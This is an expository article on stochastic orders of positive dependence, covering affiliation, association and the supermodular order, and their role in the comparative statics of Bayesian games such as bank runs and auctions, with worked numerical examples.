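# Stochastic orders of positive dependence in the comparative statics of games

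## Joint distributions, complementarity and Bayesian games

A stochastic order of positive dependence ranks joint probability distributions by how strongly their variables move together. Economists use these orders in the comparative statics of games, the study of how equilibrium behaviour changes when some feature of a game changes. Here the feature is the joint distribution of what the players privately know or value, such as the estimates of rival bidders at an auction or the news that different depositors have read about their bank. Meyer and Strulovici (2011), in *Increasing Interdependence of Multivariate Distributions*, list uses outside game theory, including comparisons of inequality, matching mechanisms, insurance portfolios and systemic risk among banks.

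A common account of the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank is that many depositors read the same things on Twitter, reacted in the same way and so caused a run that more varied information might have prevented. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026), in *Similarity of Information in Games*, ask more generally whether players become more willing to act as the others do when their private information becomes more alike. Answering this requires varying how alike the signals are while holding everything else fixed, including how well informed each player is.

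### Fixed marginals, changing dependence

The joint distribution of two random variables X₁ and X₂ assigns a probability to every pair of values. Summing these probabilities over all values of X₂ gives the marginal distribution of X₁. Many joint distributions can share the same marginals. The table below shows three that do, for two variables that each take the values 0 and 1. Meyer and Strulovici use the first and last to contrast perfect positive with perfect negative dependence.

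| | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always opposite | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each variable is a fair coin in every row, so observing only one of them can't distinguish the rows. Comparisons of dependence hold the marginals fixed because otherwise a change in equilibrium might come from individual players becoming more optimistic or better informed. In games where the payoff depends on an unknown state, such as the health of the bank, each signal's marginal distribution should be held fixed in every state. Each player then learns as much about the state as before, and only their uncertainty about the other players changes.

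We use a slightly richer case, the shared-signal example, throughout. Two variables each take the values 0, 1 and 2 with probability 1/3 each. With probability k they are the same draw, and with probability 1 − k they are independent draws. Each diagonal cell of the joint distribution then has probability k/3 + (1 − k)/9, and each other cell has probability (1 − k)/9. The table below shows the joint distribution at k = 0.4.

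| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 6/30 | 2/30 | 2/30 |
| X₁ = 1 | 2/30 | 6/30 | 2/30 |
| X₁ = 2 | 2/30 | 2/30 | 6/30 |

Every row and every column sums to 10/30 whatever the value of k, so k alters the dependence and leaves the marginals alone.

### A property and an order

A property such as affiliation, a condition on the joint density that a single distribution either satisfies or does not, can establish whether the two variables in the table above are positively dependent. Comparing their dependence at k = 0.4 and k = 0.1 requires an order on distributions, such as the supermodular order, which can leave some pairs unranked. A proof that two information structures (joint distributions of the players' signals) are both affiliated therefore does not show which is more dependent.

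A natural way to connect orders and concepts of positive dependence is to call a distribution positively dependent when it ranks above its independent counterpart, the distribution with the same marginals and no dependence. Whether this works depends on the concept. It works for weak association, which requires any nondecreasing function of some of the variables to have nonnegative covariance with any nondecreasing function of the others. Meyer and Strulovici define an order by requiring larger covariances for all such pairs of functions, and a distribution is weakly associated exactly when it ranks above its independent counterpart in that order.

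The same construction fails for association, in which both functions may depend on the whole vector. In Meyer and Strulovici's counterexample, two variables take the values (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) with probability 1/4 each, and (0,2) and (2,0) with probability 1/8 each. The pair is associated. Let r equal 1 when both variables are at least 1, and s equal 1 when at least one variable is 2. Each event has probability 1/2, and they occur together only at (2,2), with probability 1/4, so the covariance of r and s is zero. Under independence with the same marginals, the covariance is about 0.09, because r and s depend on the same variables.

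### Why linear correlation is a poor guide

The correlation coefficient looks like a ready-made order: compute it for both distributions and compare. The trouble is that it depends on the numbers attached to the outcomes, and those numbers are often arbitrary. Meyer and Strulovici illustrate this with three categories, low, middle and high (l < m < h). Their pair Y takes the values (l,m), (m,l), (m,m) and (h,h) with probability 1/4 each. Their pair X takes (l,l), (m,m), (m,h) and (h,m) with probability 1/4 each. All four variables are low with probability 1/4, middle with probability 1/2 and high with probability 1/4. Y has the higher correlation if the midpoint (l + h)/2 lies above m, and X has it if the midpoint lies below. Working the coefficients out gives this:

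| How the categories are scored | Correlation of Y | Correlation of X |
|---|---|---|
| l = 0, m = 1, h = 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| l = 0, m = 1, h = 3 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| l = 0, m = 2, h = 3 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| l and m merged | 1 | −1/3 |
| m and h merged | −1/3 | 1 |

The last two rows show that ranking distributions by correlation can depend on which categories a survey merges. Merging low with middle makes Y perfectly correlated and X negatively correlated, while merging middle with high does the reverse. Neither distribution should rank above the other, because the components of X are more often both low (probability 1/4 against 0), while those of Y are more often both at most middle (3/4 against 1/2). For this reason, Meyer and Strulovici consider only orders that are preserved under any nondecreasing relabelling of the outcomes, including relabellings that merge them. The shared-signal example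 avoids the problem because its correlation equals k however the three values are scored.

### Higher outcomes and higher distributions

One vector is higher than another if it is at least as large in every coordinate and larger in at least one. For two vectors x and y, the componentwise minimum x∧y (the meet) takes the smaller entry in each coordinate, and the componentwise maximum x∨y (the join) takes the larger. For example, neither x = (1,0) nor y = (0,1) is higher than the other, and their meet is (0,0) and their join is (1,1). A set of outcomes is an upper set if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains every higher one. Among pairs of zeros and ones, {(1,1)} is an upper set, and so is the set of pairs with at least one 1.

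One distribution first-order stochastically dominates another if it gives every upper set at least as much probability. For a single variable, this means that its cumulative distribution function is nowhere above the other's. Sarver (2023) proves in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes* that dominance is also equivalent to everyone whose utility is nondecreasing in the outcome weakly preferring the dominant distribution. For example, a lottery that pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise dominates one that pays 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise.

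Dominance compares levels, so it cannot rank joint distributions by dependence. Coins that always agree land on (1,1) with probability 1/2, and coins that always differ never do. But the coins that always differ show at least one 1 with probability 1, against 1/2 for the coins that always agree, so neither distribution dominates the other. If two joint distributions have the same marginals, the sum of the variables has the same mean under both, so one can dominate the other only if they are identical. In this subject, dominance is useful when applied to the conditional distribution of one player's signal given another's.

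### Complementarity

A function w is supermodular if w(x∨y) + w(x∧y) ≥ w(x) + w(y) for all x and y. On pairs of zeros and ones, this condition reduces to w(1,1) + w(0,0) ≥ w(1,0) + w(0,1). The product x₁x₂ satisfies it, since 1 + 0 ≥ 0 + 0, but the maximum of x₁ and x₂ does not, since 1 + 0 < 1 + 1. The arguments of a supermodular function are complements: raising one increases the function by at least as much when the others are higher. Its expected value therefore tends to be higher when the variables move together. For two fair coins coded as 0 and 1, the expected product is 1/2 if they always agree, 1/4 if they are independent and 0 if they always differ. One joint distribution ranks above another in the supermodular order if it gives every supermodular function at least as high an expected value.

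Increasing differences applies the same idea to a function f(x, t) of a choice x and a parameter t that the chooser takes as given. It requires that the gain from a higher choice, f(x′, t) − f(x, t), not fall as t rises. In the bank-run game of Basak and colleagues, running pays 0, and staying pays θ if the other depositor stays and θ − 1 if the other runs. At θ = 1/2, the gain from staying is −1/2 when the other runs and +1/2 when the other stays, so the payoff has increasing differences in the two depositors' actions. The condition is equivalent to supermodularity when x and t are both real numbers, but not when there are several choices, because increasing differences does not restrict how the choices interact with one another.

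Single crossing restricts only the sign of the gain from choosing a higher action over a lower one. If the higher action is at least as good at some parameter value t, it must be at least as good at every higher t, and if it is strictly better at t, it must remain strictly better. Suppose the gain is 3 at a low value of t and 1 at a high one. Increasing differences fails because the gain shrinks, but single crossing still holds because the gain stays positive.

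### When the best choice rises with a parameter

Topkis showed in 1978 that increasing differences is enough for the optimal choice to rise with the parameter. The proof takes a line. Suppose x is optimal at t, x′ is optimal at a higher t′, and the choice seems to have fallen, x > x′. Then

0 ≤ f(x, t) − f(x′, t) ≤ f(x, t′) − f(x′, t′) ≤ 0,

where the outer inequalities hold by optimality and the middle one by increasing differences. Every term is therefore zero, and both choices were optimal at both parameters. "Rises" has this exact sense for sets of optimal choices, which economists call the strong set order. The largest and the smallest optimal choice, where they exist, never fall. The theorem requires neither concavity nor differentiability, and the choice may be discrete.

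When an agent makes several choices at once, guaranteeing that they all rise with a parameter t also requires the objective to be supermodular in the choices themselves. Sarver illustrates this with the objective 3tx + (2 + t)y − (x + y)² − x² − y². A higher t raises the return to both x and y, but the solution is x = (5t − 2)/6 and y = (4 − t)/6, so y falls. As t goes from 1 to 2, x rises from 1/2 to 4/3 and y falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The two choices are substitutes, and the rise in x lowers the return to y by more than the higher t raises it.

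Milgrom and Shannon (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, show that for a single real choice, the set of optimal choices rises with t for every feasible set if and only if the objective satisfies single crossing. Necessity already follows from feasible sets with just two elements. For several choices, they add quasisupermodularity, an ordinal counterpart of supermodularity. These conditions are weaker than Topkis's and apply to cases that his does not cover directly. For example, a seller with unit cost c and demand p^(−α) earns (p − c)p^(−α), which has neither increasing nor decreasing differences in price p and elasticity α. Its logarithm has decreasing differences, and taking logarithms does not change the optimum, so the best price falls as demand becomes more elastic.

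Single crossing is weaker than increasing differences, and subtracting a linear charge can destroy it. In the earlier example, a charge of 2 for the high action makes its gain 1 at the low parameter and −1 at the high one, so the agent's choice falls as the parameter rises. Sarver proves that single crossing holds after every such charge only if the original function has increasing differences. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, note that the sum of functions with single crossing need not have it. This matters for players with private information because their expected payoffs are weighted sums over what the others might know.

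Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”*, relax the conditions for comparisons of just two situations, such as a tax and a subsidy. Neither objective needs to be quasisupermodular, so long as some objective between them is. An objective is between the two if any higher choice that is better under the lower objective is also better under the middle one, and any that is better under the middle one is also better under the upper one. With a tax and a subsidy, the objective under no policy can be the middle one.

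### Bayesian games

In a Bayesian game each player has a type, which is private information such as a signal or a valuation, and chance draws the types from a joint distribution that the players know. John Harsanyi introduced these games in 1967 and 1968. A strategy assigns an action to each type. A player's interim belief is the conditional distribution of the other players' types given the player's own. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium every type of every player takes an action that maximises its expected payoff, given its interim belief and the other players' strategies.

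Suppose two firms draw their types s from the shared-signal example and decide whether to adopt a technology. Adopting pays s − 7/4, plus 1 if the other firm also adopts, and declining pays 0. Type 2 always adopts because it gains at least 1/4, and type 0 never does because it would lose at least 3/4. Type 1 gains −3/4 plus the probability that the other firm adopts, so its choice depends on its interim belief. Adoption by types 1 and 2 is an equilibrium exactly when k is at least 1/4. At k = 0.4, type 1 expects the other firm to adopt with probability 0.8 and gains 0.05 by adopting. Under independence the probability is 2/3, and type 1 would lose by adopting. Adoption by type 2 alone is an equilibrium at every k, because type 1 then puts a probability of at most 1/3 on the other firm adopting.

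The marginals stayed the same, and only the interim beliefs changed. More correlation does not always shift them in this direction. Basak and colleagues construct a bank-run example in which more correlated signals make the largest possible run smaller, because a depositor with the middle signal thinks the other depositor is less likely to run.

Both equilibria of the adoption game are in monotone strategies, in which a higher type never takes a lower action. With two actions, such a strategy is a cut-off rule, which investors commonly follow in models of bank runs and currency attacks. The argument for monotone strategies is Topkis's, with the type as the parameter and the expected payoff as the objective. If the others' strategies are monotone and actions are complements, a higher type gains more from a higher action as long as it also expects the others to have higher types. The shared-signal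 example meets this condition at k = 0.4. Types 0, 1 and 2 assign probabilities 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 to the other's type being at least 1, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to its being 2, so interim beliefs rise with type by first-order stochastic dominance. In *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities*, Vives and Van Zandt prove that if beliefs rise in this way and payoffs have increasing differences between a player's own action and the profile of types, Bayesian games with complementary actions have a greatest and a least equilibrium, both in monotone strategies. Their leading case of such beliefs comes from affiliated types.

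## Checking whether a distribution is positively dependent

Affiliation is the usual way to guarantee that a player's beliefs about the others rise with the player's own type, but it is far stronger than necessary. According to *Affiliation and Dependence in Economic Models* (de Castro, 2009), affiliation is stronger than all but one of the more than thirty concepts of positive dependence that Yanagimoto defined in 1972. The table below lists eight conditions that matter for games, each of which implies all those beneath it. A variable X is stochastically increasing in Z if its conditional distribution given Z = z rises with z in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance.

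| Condition | What it requires | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | f(x∨y)·f(x∧y) ≥ f(x)·f(y) for all x and y | If f is positive everywhere, vary two variables at a time |
| Conditionally increasing | Each variable is stochastically increasing in every group of the others | Compare conditional distributions, group by group |
| Conditionally increasing in sequence | For a given ordering, each variable is stochastically increasing in those before it | One comparison of conditional distributions per variable |
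| Association | Any two nondecreasing functions of the whole vector have nonnegative covariance | Compare P(A and B) with P(A)·P(B) for all upper sets A and B |
| Weak association | The same, for functions of disjoint groups of variables | The same, for upper sets that involve disjoint groups |
| Positive supermodular dependence | Every supermodular function has at least the mean it has under independence | Usually by deriving it from a stronger condition |
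| Positive orthant dependence | The variables are all high together, and all low together, at least as often as under independence | One inequality of each kind for every vector of thresholds |
| Nonnegative covariance | cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) ≥ 0 for every pair | Compute the covariances |

For two variables, positive orthant dependence goes by the name of positive quadrant dependence.

### Checking affiliation and association

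The affiliation inequality is equivalent to ln f being supermodular. For a smooth, positive density, this means that ∂² ln f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair of variables. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) takes this test from Topkis. In a two-way table with no empty cells, it is enough to check that in each block of four neighbouring cells, the product of the low-low and high-high cells is at least the product of the other two. A three-by-three table has four such blocks. With more than two variables, the same test applies to each pair at every fixed value of the others.

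Checking the pairwise inequalities is not enough when some outcomes have probability zero. Suppose that three variables take the values (1,0,0) and (0,1,1) with probability 1/2 each. Fixing any one variable leaves a single possible outcome, so every pairwise inequality is 0 ≥ 0. Yet the first two variables always differ, so they are not positively dependent. The full inequality fails because the meet (0,0,0) and the join (1,1,1) both have probability zero, while the product of the two possible outcomes' probabilities is 1/4.

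Association takes much more work to check from its definition, as *Total positivity in Markov structures* (2015) also notes. A three-by-three table has 20 upper sets, counting the empty set and the whole table, and three variables with three values each have 980. In practice, theorists usually verify affiliation or one of the two slightly weaker conditions, each of which implies association.

### From affiliation to association

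Affiliation implies that each variable is stochastically increasing in any group Z of the others. Affiliation passes to subsets of the variables, so let f be the joint density of X and Z, and take t < t′ and z ≤ z′. Applying the inequality to (t, z′) and (t′, z) gives

f(t′, z′)·f(t, z) ≥ f(t, z′)·f(t′, z).

The ratio f(t, z′)/f(t, z) therefore rises with t. Raising z to z′ shifts relative weight towards higher values of X at every point of the scale, which is a stronger condition than first-order stochastic dominance.

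Checking that a distribution is conditionally increasing means checking that each variable is stochastically increasing in every group of the others, including single variables. *An MTP2 property for conditional distributions* (Fuchs and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which X₃ is stochastically increasing in the pair (X₁, X₂) but not in X₁ alone. X₃ is 0 with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 when (X₁, X₂) is (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Because X₁ and X₂ usually differ and X₂ has the larger effect, the probability that X₃ is 0 given X₁ alone rises from 0.42 to 0.6 as X₁ goes from 0 to 1.

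A conditionally increasing vector is conditionally increasing in sequence for every ordering of its variables, but a vector that is conditionally increasing in sequence for one ordering may not be conditionally increasing. Suppose (X₁, X₂) takes the values (0,0), (0,2), (1,1) and (1,2) with probability 1/4 each. Given X₁ = 0, X₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and given X₁ = 1, it is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so X₂ is stochastically increasing in X₁. But X₁ is not stochastically increasing in X₂, because the probability that X₁ = 1 rises from 0 to 1 and then falls to 1/2 as X₂ goes from 0 to 1 to 2.

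The step from increasing in sequence to association uses the fact that two nondecreasing functions r and s of a single variable have nonnegative covariance. If X and X′ are independent draws, the product (r(X) − r(X′))·(s(X) − s(X′)) is never negative, and its mean is twice the covariance. Now let r and s depend on X₁, …, Xₙ. With the first n − 1 variables fixed, they are functions of Xₙ alone, so

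E[rs | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁] ≥ R·S,

where R and S are the conditional means of r and s. Both are nondecreasing in the first n − 1 variables, because r and s are and because Xₙ is stochastically increasing in those variables. Repeating the argument removes Xₙ₋₁, then Xₙ₋₂ and so on, and leaves E[rs] ≥ E[r]·E[s].

Association does not imply either of the increasing conditions. For example, in the associated pair from the previous section, whose values are either equal or else 0 and 2, a player with type 1 is certain that the other's type is at least 1, whereas a player with type 2 gives this a probability of 2/3.

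### From association to covariance

Esary, Proschan and Walkup introduced association in 1967. Association implies weak association, which requires the same inequality for fewer functions. The converse fails even for two variables. Suppose (0,0) has probability 0.25, (1,1) has 0.35, (2,2) has 0.20, and (0,2) and (2,0) have 0.10 each. Both variables are at least 1 with probability 0.55, and at least one of them is 2 with probability 0.40. Association would require these events to occur together with probability at least 0.22, but they occur together only at (2,2), which has probability 0.20. The pair is still weakly associated. The closest case is the event that the first variable is at least 1 and the second is 2, which has probability 0.20, compared with 0.195 under independence.

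Christofides and Vaggelatou (2004), in *A connection between supermodular ordering and positive/negative association*, settled an open question by proving that association implies positive supermodular dependence. Weak association is enough, by the following argument for variables with values 0, 1, 2 and so on. Replace X₁ by an independent variable with the same distribution, and leave the other variables alone. For a supermodular w, the gain from raising the first argument from t − 1 to t, call it Dₜ(X₂, …, Xₙ), is nondecreasing in the other variables. The replacement lowers the mean of w by the sum over t of

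cov(1{X₁ ≥ t}, Dₜ(X₂, …, Xₙ)),

where 1{X₁ ≥ t} equals 1 when X₁ is at least t and 0 otherwise. Weak association makes every term nonnegative. Doing the same for X₂ and each later variable ends at the independent vector.

The converse fails in the following example. X₁ is a fair coin toss with values 0 and 1. If X₁ = 1, X₂ and X₃ are separate fair tosses, and if X₁ = 0, both equal the result of a single fair toss. Every supermodular function has a mean at least as large as it would have if the three variables were independent, because the only departure from independence makes X₂ and X₃ agree. But X₂ and X₃ are both 1 with probability 1/4 when X₁ = 1 and 1/2 when X₁ = 0, so the covariance of X₁ with X₂X₃ is negative.

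Positive supermodular dependence implies positive orthant dependence because the indicator that every variable reaches its threshold is supermodular, and so is the indicator that none exceeds its threshold. The converse fails with enough variables. For example, four coins could all show 1 with probability 1/8, all show 0 with probability 1/8, and otherwise show exactly two 1s, with each pair of coins equally likely to show them. Any two coins both show 1 with probability 1/4 and any three with probability 1/8, as under independence, while all four do so with probability 1/8 instead of 1/16. The same holds for 0s, so orthant dependence holds. But the number of 1s in excess of two, counted as zero if there are two or fewer, is supermodular because it is a convex function of the sum, and its mean is 1/4 instead of the 3/8 under independence, so supermodular dependence fails.

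Covariance comes last. For variables with values 0, 1, 2 and so on,

cov(X₁, X₂) = Σₛ Σₜ [P(X₁ ≥ s, X₂ ≥ t) − P(X₁ ≥ s)·P(X₂ ≥ t)],

where s and t run over 1, 2 and so on. Quadrant dependence makes every bracket nonnegative. The covariance of nondecreasing functions r(X₁) and s(X₂) is a weighted sum of the same brackets, with nonnegative weights, so for two variables weak association, positive supermodular dependence and quadrant dependence are a single condition. Nonnegative covariance is weaker, because negative brackets can hide behind positive ones. The pair Y in the previous section's correlation table has correlation 0.5 when its categories are scored 0, 1 and 2, but its variables are never both low, which would happen with probability 1/16 under independence.

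### Beliefs that rise with one's own type

The theorem of Vives and Van Zandt on monotone equilibria requires each player's beliefs about all the others, taken jointly, to rise with the player's own type. Fuchs and Wang note that for two players this is equivalent to the conditionally increasing property. They call the general condition by its name in statistics, positive dependence through the stochastic ordering, but their version compares only the probabilities of jointly low outcomes.

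With more players, the conditionally increasing property implies rising beliefs, which in turn imply positive supermodular dependence. The first implication holds because one can construct the other players' types one at a time, each stochastically increasing in the player's own type and in the types already constructed. The second holds because the replacement argument above uses only the covariance between one variable and a nondecreasing function of the rest.

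A player's beliefs about the others' types can rise with the player's own type even when the distribution fails the increasing conditions. Suppose that three players each have type 0 or 1. All three have type 0 with probability 0.25, each outcome with exactly one 1 has probability 0.05, and each of the four outcomes with at least two 1s has probability 0.15. A player of type 1 believes that at least one other player has type 1 with probability 0.9, that any particular other does with probability 0.6, and that both do with probability 0.3. For a player of type 0, these probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so beliefs rise weakly with type. But given that player 3 has type 1, the probability that player 1 has type 1 falls from 0.75 if player 2 has type 0 to 0.5 if player 2 has type 1, which violates the increasing conditions.

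For two variables with a joint density, de Castro (2007), in *Affiliation, Equilibrium Existence and the Revenue Ranking of Auctions*, places another condition between affiliation and rising beliefs, which is useful in the theory of first-price auctions. The condition is that F(y|x)/f(y|x), the conditional distribution function divided by the conditional density, does not rise with x. Affiliation implies this because the ratio adds up f(z|x)/f(y|x) over all z ≤ y, and none of these terms rises with x. The condition implies rising beliefs because f(y|x)/F(y|x) is the slope of ln F(y|x) in y. If this slope is steeper at a higher x, ln F(y|x) must be lower everywhere below the top of the range, where it reaches zero. De Castro proves that neither converse holds.

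### Two binary variables

All these distinctions disappear for two variables that each take two values. Write p₁₁ for the probability that both are 1, and likewise for the other cells. Then

cov(X₁, X₂) = p₁₁ − (p₁₁ + p₁₀)(p₁₁ + p₀₁) = p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁.

The right-hand side is nonnegative exactly when the affiliation inequality holds. The weakest condition on the list therefore implies the strongest, so all the conditions are equivalent. Examples with two signals, good news and bad news, cannot show whether a result depends on affiliation or only on positive correlation.

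For three or more binary variables, the equivalence holds only among the conditions near the top of the list. Fuchs and Wang prove that if every outcome has positive probability and each variable is stochastically increasing in all the others jointly, then the variables are affiliated. In the three-player example above, every outcome has positive probability, and the distribution satisfies rising beliefs but not affiliation.

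### The shared-signal example

In the shared-signal example, raising a player's own type moves a share k of the probability over the other's type upwards and leaves the rest where it was. Each variable is therefore stochastically increasing in the other for every k. But take the outcomes (0,2) and (1,1), whose meet is (0,1) and whose join is (1,2). Affiliation requires f(0,1)·f(1,2) to be at least f(0,2)·f(1,1), that is,

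((1 − k)/9)² ≥ ((1 − k)/9)·(k/3 + (1 − k)/9).

This inequality fails for every k strictly between 0 and 1. At k = 0.4, for example, the left side is 4/900 and the right side is 12/900. The two sides are equal at k = 0, where the types are independent, and both are zero at k = 1, where the types are identical, so the example is affiliated only in those two cases. De Castro's intermediate condition also fails. At k = 0.4 and y = 1, the ratio of the distribution function to the probability falls from 4 for type 0 to 4/3 for type 1, then rises to 2 for type 2.

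Independent draws are affiliated, and so are draws that are always identical, but a mixture of the two need not be. Fuchs and Wang find the same pattern with three or more continuous variables. When the variables are the same draw (up to relabelling) with probability α and independent otherwise, beliefs about the others satisfy Fuchs and Wang's condition at every α. But the joint density exists and satisfies the affiliation inequality only at α = 0, because continuous variables that coincide with positive probability have no ordinary joint density. Milgrom and Weber give a general definition of affiliation for such cases, which the next subsection explains. *Lattice-Based Characterizations and Inference for Multivariate Dependence* (2026) develops total positivity, the statisticians' name for affiliation, without assuming a density.

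### Conditioning on what a player learns

Affiliation is special because it is preserved under conditioning on any sublattice, a set of outcomes that contains the meet and join of any two of its members. Every rectangle, which restricts each variable to its own set of values, is a sublattice. Milgrom and Weber define variables as affiliated if they are associated conditional on every sublattice, and prove that this definition is equivalent to the density inequality whenever a density exists.

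Half of the proof is short. Multiplying an affiliated density by the indicator of a sublattice leaves it affiliated, and affiliation implies association. For the other half, take two outcomes x and y and condition on the four points x, y, x∨y and x∧y. Let A be the event that the outcome is at least x in every coordinate and B the event that it is at least y. Within the four points, A contains x and x∨y, B contains y and x∨y, and only x∨y belongs to both. Association then requires

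f(x∨y)·[f(x) + f(y) + f(x∨y) + f(x∧y)] ≥ [f(x) + f(x∨y)]·[f(y) + f(x∨y)],

and cancelling common terms leaves the affiliation inequality. With continuous variables the four points have probability zero, so Milgrom and Weber use small cubes around them and pass to the limit.

For two variables, x and y are then opposite corners of a rectangle, and positive quadrant dependence at those corners is the same as the affiliation inequality. Two variables are therefore affiliated exactly when they remain positively quadrant dependent after conditioning on any rectangle. The shared-signal example fails this test. Before a player learns anything about the other's type, beliefs rise with the player's own type. At k = 0.4, this is no longer true once the player learns that the other's type is not 0, because a player of type 0 then gives probability 1/2 to the other having type 2, while a player of type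 1 gives it only 1/4.

Affiliation matters in games where players learn about one another as they play. In an ascending auction, for example, a bidder who sees that a rival is still active learns that the rival's signal lies above some level. Milgrom and Weber prove that if variables are affiliated, the mean of any nondecreasing function of them, conditional on each variable lying in an interval, is nondecreasing in every endpoint of every interval. Much of their auction theory relies on this property.

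### Relabelling, dropping, sorting and adding variables

Affiliation survives several operations that economists perform on signals:

- Replacing each variable by a nondecreasing function of itself preserves it, so the units of measurement do not matter.
- Dropping variables preserves it, because a sublattice defined by the remaining variables is also a sublattice of the full set of outcomes.
- Sorting preserves it when the density is symmetric. If n bidders have affiliated signals, one bidder's signal and the ranked signals of the others, from highest to lowest, are affiliated. Their joint density is a constant times the original density on the set where the ranking holds, and that set is a sublattice.

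Adding affiliated variables together can destroy affiliation. Let v be a fair coin with values 0 and 1, and let each of two players see v plus an independent error that is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The common part is affiliated, since both players have the same v, and so are the independent errors. But the outcomes (0,2) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8, while their meet (0,1) and join (1,2) never occur, because the signals are always both even or both odd. The signals also fail the weaker condition that a player's beliefs about the other's signal rise with her own. A player who sees 1 is certain that the other's signal is at least 1, but a player who sees 2 assigns this probability 1/2.

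Unlike affiliation, association is preserved when variables are combined by nondecreasing functions, because a nondecreasing function of nondecreasing functions is nondecreasing. Sums of associated variables are therefore associated, and so are the two signals above. De Castro (2009) uses this weakness of affiliation to argue against assuming it in auctions for oil and mineral rights. A bidder estimates several things, such as the size of the reserve and the quality of the oil, and computes a value from them. Each estimate may be affiliated across bidders while the computed values are not.

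### Normal variables

The logarithm of a normal density is quadratic, and its cross-derivative with respect to xᵢ and xⱼ is minus the corresponding entry of Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix. Normal variables are therefore affiliated exactly when no off-diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹ is positive. Loren Pitt proved in 1982 that they are associated whenever their covariances are all nonnegative, so for normal variables association, nonnegative covariance and every condition between the two in strength are equivalent. Rising beliefs are also equivalent to these conditions, because a change in one variable shifts the conditional means of the others in proportion to their covariances with it and does not change their conditional covariance matrix.

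An off-diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹ has the opposite sign to the partial correlation, which is the correlation between two variables once the others are known. With three variables, affiliation requires each correlation to be at least the product of the other two. The correlations 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 meet this condition. Now let X₁ have correlation 0.6 with both X₂ and X₃, and let X₂ and X₃ have correlation 0.1. The partial correlation of X₂ and X₃ given X₁ is

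(0.1 − 0.6·0.6)/(1 − 0.6²) = −0.26/0.64 ≈ −0.41.

The variables are associated but not affiliated, because a player who knows X₁ and sees a higher X₂ should expect a lower X₃. They are conditionally increasing in sequence only for some orderings. In the order X₂, X₃, X₁, each variable rises with its predecessors, since regressing X₁ on the other two gives coefficients of about 0.55 on both. The order X₁, X₂, X₃ does not have this property, because regressing X₃ on the other two gives a coefficient of −0.41 on X₂.

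With only two normal variables, a nonnegative correlation is enough for affiliation. This result depends on normality. Fuchs and Wang note that a multivariate t-distribution, a common heavy-tailed alternative to the normal, is never conditionally increasing and therefore never affiliated.

### How restrictive affiliation is

Economists usually motivate affiliation by saying that a bidder with a high estimate should think it more likely that others have high estimates. De Castro (2009) objects that this describes positive dependence in general, and that affiliation is one of its narrowest forms. In the shared-signal example, the types fit the verbal description at every positive k but are affiliated only at k = 1.

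He also proves that affiliated densities are a small part of all densities in two senses, the first of which is topological. Among continuous densities on the unit square or a higher-dimensional cube, the non-affiliated ones form an open and dense set when the distance between two densities is the largest gap between their values. The set is open because if the affiliation inequality fails by some margin at a pair of points, it still fails there for every density close enough. It is dense because the inequality has to hold everywhere, so an arbitrarily small dent near a single point can make any affiliated density non-affiliated.

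Affiliation also appears rare when judged by the share of densities that satisfy it. De Castro's 2007 paper divides the square into k by k cells and considers densities that are constant on each cell. A density is affiliated exactly when its cell averages are affiliated for every k. In simulations, the affiliated share of these grid densities shrinks very quickly as k grows.

| Cells per side | Affiliated share |
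|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1% |
| 4 | about 0.01% |
| 5 | about one in a million |
| 6 | below one in ten million |

Any measure on densities that induces a bounded density on each grid, with the same bound throughout, therefore gives affiliated densities measure zero.

Both results depend on how rough the densities may be. The topological proof uses dents that are small in height but arbitrarily steep. A footnote in the 2009 paper extends the theorem to differentiable densities under the standard distance for them, but the extension fails if the distance includes second derivatives. For example, the density proportional to exp(xy) has ∂² ln f/∂x∂y = 1, and any density close enough to it in value and in its first two derivatives keeps this cross-derivative positive and is therefore affiliated. The grid simulations draw densities in which neighbouring cells can differ sharply, and many conditions become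 rare among them. Among grid densities for which a first-price auction has a symmetric increasing equilibrium, the share with rising beliefs, including the affiliated ones, falls from about 15% with three cells per side to about 0.01% with five. Still, the theorems show that a modeller needs a reason to assume affiliation and cannot treat it as typical of dependent signals.

Milgrom and Weber give a sufficient condition for signals to be affiliated. Suppose the signals are independent given a common state s, such as the amount of oil under a tract, and each signal has the monotone likelihood ratio property, meaning that a higher signal is relatively more likely in a higher state. In other words, each signal's density given the state, g(x|s), satisfies the affiliation inequality in x and s. The joint density of the state and the signals is h(s)·g(x₁|s)···g(xₙ|s), where h is the density of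 the state. Products of affiliated functions are affiliated, so the state and the signals are affiliated together. The signals alone are also affiliated, because integrating out the state preserves affiliation.

De Castro answers that conditional independence alone does not imply affiliation, and that assuming the likelihood ratio property amounts to assuming affiliation between the signal and the state. The logic is correct, as the example with errors of 0 and 2 shows. If each signal only rises with the state in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, the signals are associated but need not be affiliated. However, the likelihood ratio property is easier to judge than affiliation among all the signals, because it concerns one signal and one state, whatever the number of players. Many standard families of distributions also satisfy it. For instance, when a signal is the state plus independent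 noise, the property holds exactly when the logarithm of the noise density is concave, as it is for normal noise.

The other defence of affiliation is that it is tractable. De Castro accepts that economists often adopt an assumption because it works, but adds that the same reasoning would favour independence. Affiliation does allow more than independence, since it lets beliefs vary with a player's type and keeps them ordered as the player learns about the others. The argument from a common state covers players who each make a separate noisy measurement of one quantity, but not players who sometimes receive the same report, as depositors may when they read the same news. The shared-signal example is the simplest model of that case.

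## Ranking two distributions of a pair of variables

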